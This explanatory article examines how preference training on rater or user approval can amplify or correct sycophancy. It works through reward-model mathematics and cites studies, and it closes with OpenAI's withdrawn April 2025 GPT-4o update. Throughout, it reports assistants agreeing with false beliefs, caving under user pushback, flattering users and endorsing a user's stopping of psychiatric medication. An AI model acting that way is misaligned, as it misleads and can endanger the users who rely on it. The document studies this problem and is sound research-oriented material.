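# Does training language models for user satisfaction amplify or correct human judgment biases?

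## How user approval becomes a training signal, and what counts as amplifying a bias

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text a word or part of a word at a time. In one stage of training, developers push the model towards answers that people, or a model of people's preferences, favour. The best-known form of this preference-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is much of the reason assistants are pleasant to use, but it also ties their behaviour to human judgment, which errs in regular ways. People favour evidence for what they already believe, feel surer than they should, and mistake fluent writing for accurate writing. Training on approval could leave these errors unchanged, strengthen them or weaken them, and the finished assistant could then have any of these effects on the errors of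 the people who read its answers.

### From a pretrained model to a chat assistant

A pretrained model has been trained only to predict what comes next in a text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised September 2026) compares such a model with one trained further to be an assistant. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an online gambling law. The assistant model, Tülu 3 405B, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office.

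OpenAI published an early and much-copied recipe for that further training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The company hired about 40 contractors to help turn the pretrained GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next the contractors ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, for a training set of about 33,000 prompts. The developers used the pairwise comparisons in these rankings (36 in a ranking of nine answers) to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, which involves no human readers, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model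 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

With nothing to hold it back, this last step can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which, seen as a probability distribution over answers, goes by the name of the base policy. How hard training pushes towards the score, against that penalty, is the optimisation strength, β. The notation follows Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*: at β = 0 the model stays as it was, and at a very large β it gives almost nothing but its highest-scoring answers. (Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter for the size of the penalty, so their β runs the other way.)

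Developers have expanded the training process since 2022. Lambert describes preference training as one of three parts of what they now call post-training, along with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematics. In his account, preference training mostly shapes style, meaning tone, format and warmth. When a program can check the result, the score doesn't have to depend on anyone's taste, but usually no program can check advice about a quarrel or an opinion of an essay, so those scores depend on what people liked.

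### What the score contains

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability of choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose that 70 of 100 raters (the people whose comparisons or scores go into training) prefer answer A. Solving the formula for the difference gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.70 / 0.30), or about 0.85. A difference of 0 corresponds to an even split, and a difference of 1.7 corresponds to about 85% of raters preferring A. Adding 10 to both r(A) and r(B) doesn't change the predicted split, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

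Training reaches the 0.85 by minimizing a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the rater chose. When the difference is 0, the average penalty over the 100 raters is 0.69. At 0.85 it falls to its minimum, 0.61. At 3 it rises to 0.95, because the reward model assigns very little probability to the answer that 30 of the raters chose. A well-trained reward model therefore records how divided the raters were as well as which answer most of them preferred.

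A recorded preference does not include the reason for the choice. The chosen answer may have been more accurate, kinder, or longer, or it may have agreed with something the person asking had unintentionally revealed. Any feature of the text that correlates with being chosen can raise an answer's score.

The formula allows for human error, but only if it is random. If some raters choose at random, the 70% moves towards 50% and the difference shrinks, but A stays ahead. If raters err in the same direction, the worse answer can come out ahead. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and are asked whether she is more likely to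 be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the latter, which cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on such choices would give the wrong answer the higher score, and hiring more raters of the same kind would make the estimate of their preference more precise without correcting the mistake.

### What "user satisfaction" can mean

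Companies draw on several signals under this heading, and the signals do not measure the same thing.

Paid raters compare answers to prompts that were mostly written by other people. Ouyang and colleagues chose their raters with a screening test and gave them written instructions. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that raters could misjudge what a user had wanted. The instructions told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. At Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, asked raters to rank the replies of social chat characters by how engaging they were. Both studies use raters' comparisons in the sense of the formula above, but a high score mainly reflects helpfulness in the first and engagement in the second.

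Thumbs and emoji reactions come from the users themselves, who know what they wanted, but few users give them. In a nine-week sample from a coding assistant, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users put a heart on roughly 0.1% of messages from Meta's general chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict those hearts, counting messages without a heart as negative examples, although most of them had received no feedback at all. The hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, and users often gave one to say goodbye.

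Han and colleagues then tuned three versions of the chatbot, with no weight, a small weight and a larger weight on predicted hearts, and tested them with live users. The version with the larger weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none and had a more "bubbly" tone, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Training too strongly for hearts produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which fit how people gave hearts but did not improve the answers. OpenAI likewise added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in an April 2025 update, which it soon withdrew.

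Return visits show whether people keep using a chatbot, but not whether they liked a particular answer. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, and contrasts long-term usefulness with "whether you liked the answer in the moment". Approval and return visits are somewhat related. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and cheerful people who like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

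Return visits can shape a company's models even if it doesn't train on them, because the company can use them to decide which version to keep. Nie and colleagues did something close to this. Their main reward came from raters' rankings, but they also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue within ten minutes, and used those predictions to help select training examples. They then compared each new version with its predecessor in a seven-day test on randomly assigned users, measuring how regularly and how much people engaged. Seven of the eight versions beat their predecessors. On samples of user conversations, the reward model scored the remaining version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but the amount of engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. Neither the reward model's scores nor the engagement measures show whether users came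 away better informed.

### The biases in question

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek evidence that fits what one already believes, or to give such evidence too much weight. For example, a man who suspects that a colleague dislikes him remembers that she didn't return his greeting but forgets that she brought him coffee.

*Overconfidence* is being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. Someone who says she is 90% sure of each of ten quiz answers but gets six right is overconfident. If she had got nine right, she would have been well calibrated, meaning that her confidence matched how often she was right.

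The *fluency effect* is the tendency to judge a statement truer or better because it is easy to read or process. The same advice on back pain may seem sounder in a clean leaflet than in a smudged photocopy with long sentences.

*Self-serving judgment* is the tendency to reach conclusions that flatter or benefit the person judging. For example, when two flatmates each estimate their own share of the housework, the shares might add up to 130%.

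All of these can occur in raters and in users. *Sycophancy*, in contrast, is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the facts or the merits warrant. Shapira and colleagues measure a narrower version, the average rate at which a model's answers endorse a false belief that the user has stated or implied in the prompt. Their definition excludes mistakes the model would have made without a hint from the user, so experimenters usually ask a question twice, once neutrally and once with an addition such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and compare the answers.

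### Amplified compared with what?

"Amplify" means to make stronger than in some baseline, and the literature on this subject has at least three to choose from.

One baseline is the model before tuning. Shapira and colleagues use it to derive the conditions under which preference-based training makes a model more sycophantic than the base policy. This baseline isolates the effect of preference training only if it is taken just before that step, which matters when reading older results. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to tasks such as summarising a given text, against 41% for GPT-3. This is a real correction, but it cannot be attributed to the preference step alone, because GPT-3 had had neither the written demonstrations nor the preference training. The result also does not carry over to agreement with users. Shapira and colleagues,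 working with more recent reward models, found that selecting for high scores raised sycophancy on some prompts and lowered it on others.

Another baseline is the raters. If they favour agreeable answers, a model that favours them more has amplified the raters' bias, and one that favours them less has corrected it, even though it learned from them. The last baseline is what the user believed before the conversation. To use it, the experimenter has to ask people what they believe before and after they talk to the assistant, preferably alongside a comparison group, since people also change their minds for other reasons.

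The same system can get a different result on each. In an invented example, 100 users write to an assistant, all convinced that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. The base policy agrees in 20 answers and corrects the belief in 80. Raters who see one answer of each kind choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. If all agreeable answers share one score and all corrections another, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 60/40. The odds rise from 20:80 to 30:80, or about 27 agreeable answers in 100. The other 73 users get a correction, and suppose 40 of them accept it.

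| Baseline | Before, or in the raters | With the tuned model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 20 of 100 answers agree | 27 of 100 agree | amplified |
| Raters | 60 of 100 choices favour agreement | 27 of 100 answers agree | corrected |
| Users before the conversation | 100 of 100 hold the false belief | 60 of 100 still hold it | corrected |

So the training made the model more sycophantic, and its users still left better informed than they came. They would have done slightly better with the untuned model, whose 80 corrections would have persuaded about 44 of them at the same rate. Greater optimisation strength alters the picture again. At β = 5 the same arithmetic gives 65 agreeable answers in 100, more than the raters' own 60, and the raters' bias too has now grown. (The comparison with raters is rough in any case, because choosing between two finished answers is a different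 task from writing one. A fair test would set both the same task.)

### Biased answers and biased users

The table's figures for the base policy and the tuned model measure what answers contain, while its figures for users measure what people believe. A bias can occur in a model's answers without occurring in its user, and vice versa.

Sycophancy and the strengthening of a user's bias can occur separately. A teacher who types a false claim to test an assistant may get a thoroughly sycophantic reply without changing her beliefs, so a survey of beliefs would miss the sycophancy. The opposite case is easier to overlook. A man who has almost decided to leave his job asks for good reasons to leave, gets five sound ones, asks for five more, and ends the conversation more certain than before. Every answer was accurate and did what he asked. His questions reflected confirmation bias, though, and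 the conversation may have strengthened it, which a count of sycophantic answers would miss.

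## Why raters' preference for agreement can grow in training

### What early preference data rewarded

By 2023 some researchers suspected that assistants agreed too readily because raters had rewarded agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence in raters' comparisons that Anthropic had already collected. They first tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that all five tended to side with the user. When a user's question included a hesitant wrong guess, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users doubted Claude 1.3's answers, it wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Those models are now outdated, but later work still builds on the analysis of raters' choices.

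Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They fitted a logistic regression, which assigns each feature a weight, adds the weights of the features on which two answers differ, and converts the total into a probability that raters preferred one of them. On pairs held back from the fitting, the regression correctly predicted the raters' choice 71.3% of the time, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

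Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of a rater's choice. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that a rater would choose a response by more than about six percentage points, all else equal. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

A recent reanalysis suggests that part of this preference was justified. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) regraded hh-rlhf with a language model that judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. It was 14.7 for contested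 moral claims, so raters also favored agreement when the user was not plainly right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified approval can cause trouble, because a reward model may learn from it to score agreement highly in general.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the choice between truth and agreement directly, using 266 common misconceptions. They compared answers that persuasively endorsed each misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a human-written correction with no explanation 95% of the time, but this comparison was lopsided because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, though the endorsement still beat it 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also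 preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's misconception, so their errors show how hard it is to spot a well-written falsehood more than a wish to have their own views confirmed.

The effect on the assistant was less clear. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt (best-of-N selection). With more answers to choose from, the selected answer was less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback on their work. It was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Raters' preference for agreement was evidently not enough to predict whether training would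 make the model more or less sycophantic.

### How scores change what a model writes

Shapira and colleagues, in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, derived the conditions under which agreement rises or falls. They start from the trade-off in preference-based training between raising the score and staying close to the base policy. For each prompt, ideal training finds the policy that maximises

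average score − (1/β) × distance from the base policy

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution has a simple form. If r(y) is the score of an answer y, then

tuned probability of y = base probability of y × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a weight that grows with its score, then divided by Z, the average weight over the base policy's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The result is a tilted version of the base policy. If one answer scores 1 higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 20 at β = 3.

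To see what the tilt does to agreement, let g(y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of g is then the rate of agreement. Under the tuned policy this average equals the base policy's average of g × e^(β·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's own average of g leaves

change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

where Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore rises exactly when, among the answers the base policy already gives, the agreeing ones tend to carry the larger weights. The derivation uses no property of agreement in particular, so the same rule covers any feature of an answer, including its length.

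Because each answer here either agrees or corrects, the covariance reduces to a comparison of two groups. Let p1 be the share of the base policy's answers that agree and p0 the share that correct, and let m1 and m0 be the average weights in the two groups. Then

change in agreement = p1 · p0 · (m1 − m0) / Z, with Z = p1·m1 + p0·m0

The sign of m1 − m0 gives the direction of the change, and the product p1·p0 affects its size. The product is largest when the base policy is evenly split between agreeing with the belief and correcting it, and close to zero when the policy almost always corrects it.

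### A preference of 70% that becomes 84%

Suppose that a prompt contains a false belief, that the base policy agrees with it 30% of the time, and that raters choosing between an agreeing answer and a correcting one pick the agreeing one 70% of the time. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another.

A preference of 70% again means a score difference of about 0.85. If agreeing answers score 0.85 and correcting ones score 0, the weights at β = 1 are m1 = e^0.85 = 2.33 and m0 = 1, which gives Z = 0.3 × 2.33 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.4. The change in agreement is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.33 / 1.4 = 0.20, so the rate rises from 30% to 50%. At β = 3, m1 is 12.7 and Z is 4.51, so the change is 0.54 and the rate rises to about 84%.

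| How often raters pick agreement in mixed pairs | Base policy agrees | Tuned policy at β = 1 | Tuned policy at β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 84% |
| 56% | 30% | 35% | 47% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

In the top row, the model ends up agreeing more often than the raters did. Each additional unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 70/30. At β = 2 the rate reaches the raters' own 70%, but the objective has no term to keep it there. In the bottom row, the raters' preference is reversed, and the same process nearly eliminates the error. Strong optimisation makes the model give the higher-scoring answer much more often, so it can correct a bias as strongly as it can amplify one.

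The middle row uses a preference of 56%, roughly the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues estimated for any single feature. Even this slight preference raises agreement by more than half at β = 3. These rows are not estimates for commercial assistants, because the meaning of β depends on the scale of the scores, and companies rarely publish the information needed to interpret it.

Shapira and colleagues remark that amplification effectively vanishes when the base policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. This holds for gentle optimisation. If the base policy agrees only 1% of the time and raters prefer agreement in 70% of mixed pairs, the agreement rate rises to 2.3% at β = 1 and 11% at β = 3, which is still low but eleven times the starting rate.

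### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Real answers within a group vary in score, so the reward gap uses averages. It is the average score of answers that agree with the false belief minus the average score of answers that correct it. When β is small, agreement rises if this gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, taken over all mixed pairs. If the probability that raters pick the agreeing answer in a pair is 70%, for example, the log-odds for that pair are ln(0.70/0.30). The average equals the reward gap if the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choices exactly and there are enough comparisons to learn from.

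A dataset can favor agreement even if it is balanced between opinions. For example, raters may prefer answers that endorse rent control when the user supports it, and answers that condemn it when the user opposes it. If both cases are equally common, the data favors neither side of the debate, but a reward model can still learn to favor agreement with the user.

A plain count of how often agreement wins is not a reliable substitute for the log-odds, because agreement can win most comparisons while its average log-odds is negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are grovelling and absurd, win only 1% of the time. Raters then pick agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is about −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. With the 30% base policy from before, training leaves agreement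 slightly below 30% when β is below about 0.1. At higher β, agreement ends above 30%, reaching 37% at β = 1, because the tilt makes the absurd answers so rare that their low scores stop mattering.

A few very high scores can cause the opposite reversal. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% are brilliant and score 5. The average correction scores only 0.25, so the mean reward gap favours agreement. At β = 0.5, the rate of agreement rises slightly, from 30% to 31%. By β = 1, it has dropped to 12% because the few brilliant corrections carry so much weight. The mean reward gap is therefore a guide to the first small steps of training, but a poor guide to the effect of heavy optimization pressure when scores are spread out.

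People's choices also may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, the margins by which they prefer A to B and B to C may not add up to the margin by which they prefer A to C. Shapira and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strong average preference for agreement still produces a positive gap, provided the formula's errors on mixed pairs are small enough. They also construct a case with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07.

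All these results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also treat each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one conversation can change its behaviour in another.

### Testing the prediction with best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection gives a cheap way to study optimisation without retraining a model. One draws N answers from the model, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. N plays a role similar to that of β, since a larger N reaches further into the high-scoring tail. If U(y) is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y, then

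change in agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Best-of-N selection can amplify a preference for agreement more than training does, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the worked example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so best-of-N returns an agreeing answer unless all N answers are corrections. Each answer has a 70% chance of being a correction, so the rate of agreement is 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% for four answers and over 99% for sixteen. These rates would be the same if raters preferred the agreeing answer in only 51% of pairs that contain one agreeing answer and one correction. Real scores for agreeing answers and corrections overlap, which weakens the effect.

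Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from the test set that Sharma and colleagues had released. Each prompt contained either a hesitant guess by the user or a challenge to an earlier answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). A language model wrote 128 answers per prompt, 64 when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

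Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and corrections did on the rest. The share favouring agreement was slightly larger for challenges than for guesses, and the biggest of the three reward models did no better than the smallest. Whether agreement rises overall also depends on how large the score gaps are and how often the base policy agrees on each kind of prompt.

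Next, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, this time without instructions to agree or correct. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. Over the full set of prompts, a version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

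The split matches the theory's prediction, but the test was easier to pass than it looks because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, which made some match almost inevitable. The result does show that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to write carries over to another model's ordinary answers. The experiment never measured how the people who trained these reward models had chosen between agreement and correction, so it isn't evidence about the raters' own preferences.

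The 30–40% figure also has problems. The instruction to support the user forbade any hint that the user might be mistaken, and the resulting answers may have sounded warmer or more assertive than the corrections. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to this style, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Their prompts also include a template in which the user's hesitant guess is correct, so scoring agreement higher there would not be an error.

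Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether inappropriate agreement grows during training, using a language model in place of human raters. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against written grading criteria for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, one run rewarded it and a matched run rewarded its opposite. The runs that rewarded the value produced inappropriate agreement more often than the matched runs, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and with 20 values picked at random the effect went in both directions. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about deployed assistants, but it grew steadily under a fixed reward, as the theory predicts.

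### Agreement that raters did not ask for

The theory explains how training changes a tendency that the base policy already has, but not where that tendency came from. It could have come from pretraining or from the stage that usually follows, in which the model learns to imitate good answers.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every pretrained model already shifted towards a claim placed before the question, and a claim from a professor moved them further than one from a stranger with a poor record. When challenged only with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models the researchers could measure mostly kept their answers. But every later version abandoned correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from,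 even when the two had been equally certain.

This change appeared before preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only to imitate good answers gave in the most, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, giving in became more common at each stage. Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers who attribute the problem to pretraining and those who attribute it to human feedback have often measured different behaviours. They used multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without reasoning first, and their evidence comes mainly from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

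Preference training can also produce sycophancy when no rater has favoured it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, whose developers trained it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In half of the main training pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the large model's answers were better. During preference training, OLMo-3-7B's rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure from the user rose from 12% to 32%.

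Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in the training data in which a user corrected a fact, and in those both answers complied with the user. But the large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model only on pairs in which the large model's answer was preferred to the small model's, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

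This finding is consistent with the covariance result. Training on such pairs in effect rewards whatever the large model is more likely to write than the small one, including responses that back down under pressure. We therefore can't infer from a model's sycophancy that its raters were biased. Training on some prompts also changed the model's behavior on others, an effect the mathematics leaves out because it treats each prompt separately.

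### A penalty that holds agreement where it was

If agreement grows because agreeing answers score too high, a developer can lower their scores. Shapira and colleagues propose an agreement penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount λ from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. This is one of several proposed changes to the training objective.

The right size follows from the two-group formula. Subtracting λ multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by e^(−β·λ), so their average weight falls from m1 to m1 × e^(−β·λ), while m0 stays the same. Agreement stops changing when the two averages are equal, which requires

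λ = (1/β) × ln(m1 / m0)

If m1 is already no larger than m0, training does not raise agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the worked example where raters prefer agreement 70% of the time, m1/m0 is 2.33 at β = 1 and 12.7 at β = 3. Both give λ = 0.85, which equals the advantage the raters gave to agreeing answers. Agreeing and correcting answers therefore now have equal scores, and the tuned model agrees 30% of the time at either value of β. If raters favour correction instead, λ is zero and agreement still falls, to 16% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 3.

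The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing answers by the same amount, so their odds relative to one another don't change. The relative odds of the corrections don't change either, so if raters liked clear explanations, the clearest correction keeps its advantage over a muddled one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty only prevents agreement from growing, so a base policy that endorses the falsehood 30% of the time will still do so after training.

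The formula is hard to apply in practice. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts. A single λ for all prompts can keep the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement may still rise on some prompts while it falls on others. The developer must also know, during training, which users hold a false belief and which answers endorse it. An answer can support a belief just by selecting the evidence in its favour. If an automatic detector misses such answers, training will push the model towards them.

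There is some evidence that a cruder version of this penalty works. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a simple classifier to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted the classifier's output from the reward. Optimising against the corrected reward reduced sycophancy in several open models. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty in a full training process, so it is unknown whether the exact λ would preserve more of the benefits of preference training than a rougher penalty does.

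### When users rate their own conversations

Raters may favour agreement for at least two reasons: a supportive answer seems kinder, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater holds the same belief and takes the agreeing answer to be correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. That person always holds the misconception in the prompt, while another rater may not. Thumbs-up buttons and heart reactions collect judgments from the people who wrote the prompts.

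The conjecture is plausible but untested. The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who compared hh-rlhf with two other preference datasets. One is from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own prompts. The other is from Community Alignment, a project designed to capture diverse values, in which recruited annotators from five countries compare answers. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and hh-rlhf annotators favoured it by 3.4, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3.

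Those figures fit the conjecture, but the overall margins fit it less well. Across all claims, Chatbot Arena had a margin of 8.6 points, below the 10.6 of hh-rlhf, whose crowdworkers were asked to judge as if they had written the requests themselves. The three collections also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the instructions to raters, any of which could produce the contrast. A better-controlled experiment would give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, train a reward model on each group's choices, and compare the reward gaps.

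## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Users soon shared replies that praised trivial messages extravagantly or endorsed dangerous decisions. In one, ChatGPT congratulated a user who had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. On Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

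The main sources on the update are two OpenAI posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Neither post gives a rate of sycophantic answers before or after the update, so the size of the change is unknown.

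### What changed in training

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them in one model and trains it with reinforcement learning. The reward signals, which have different weights, reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

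The April update combined several changes, including changes to how OpenAI used feedback, to memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations) and to how fresh the data was. For feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from ChatGPT users. These reactions were not entirely new to its training, since OpenAI's first note described them as part of how it normally teaches its models.

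OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also chatted with it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, the company gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns.

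The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Its research on users' reliance on the assistant for emotional support was not part of the release process either. The company chose the favourable numbers over a few testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

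The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured the same kind of reaction that the update had trained the model to earn. If people give more thumbs-up to agreeable answers, training on those ratings can raise both sycophancy and the test score. Participants in later experiments did rate sycophantic answers more highly.

Timing may also have mattered. In its first note, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. People may enjoy compliments at first but tire of them within days, which could explain why trial users liked a model that other users soon complained about. However, people who post complaints are not a random sample, and OpenAI published no data that would show whether this explanation is right.

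### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI knew what it had changed in the update, what its tests had found and how users had reacted. Returning to the earlier version restored what the company called more balanced behaviour, which is good evidence that the update had caused the problem. But the rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

OpenAI's explanation is therefore an inference. The company called it an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". People often say that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data made the model sycophantic, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. To test that claim, the company would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the thumbs signal and give them the same prompts. Separating the effects of all three changes, including their interactions, would take eight models.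 OpenAI has published no such comparison.

The explanation is plausible, though, and an invented example shows how several harmless-looking changes could combine badly. The example uses the reward gap, which is the reward for an agreeing answer minus the reward for a correcting one. The primary signal gives a gap of −0.50, which favours correction, and the thumbs signal gives a gap of +0.80, which favours agreement. Another training change leads the model to write subtler agreeable answers, which the primary signal penalises by only 0.15.

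| Version | Gap from the primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Combined reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | −0.50 | 0% | −0.50 |
| Thumbs signal added | −0.50 | 20% | −0.24 |
| Other change only | −0.15 | 0% | −0.15 |
| Both changes | −0.15 | 20% | +0.04 |

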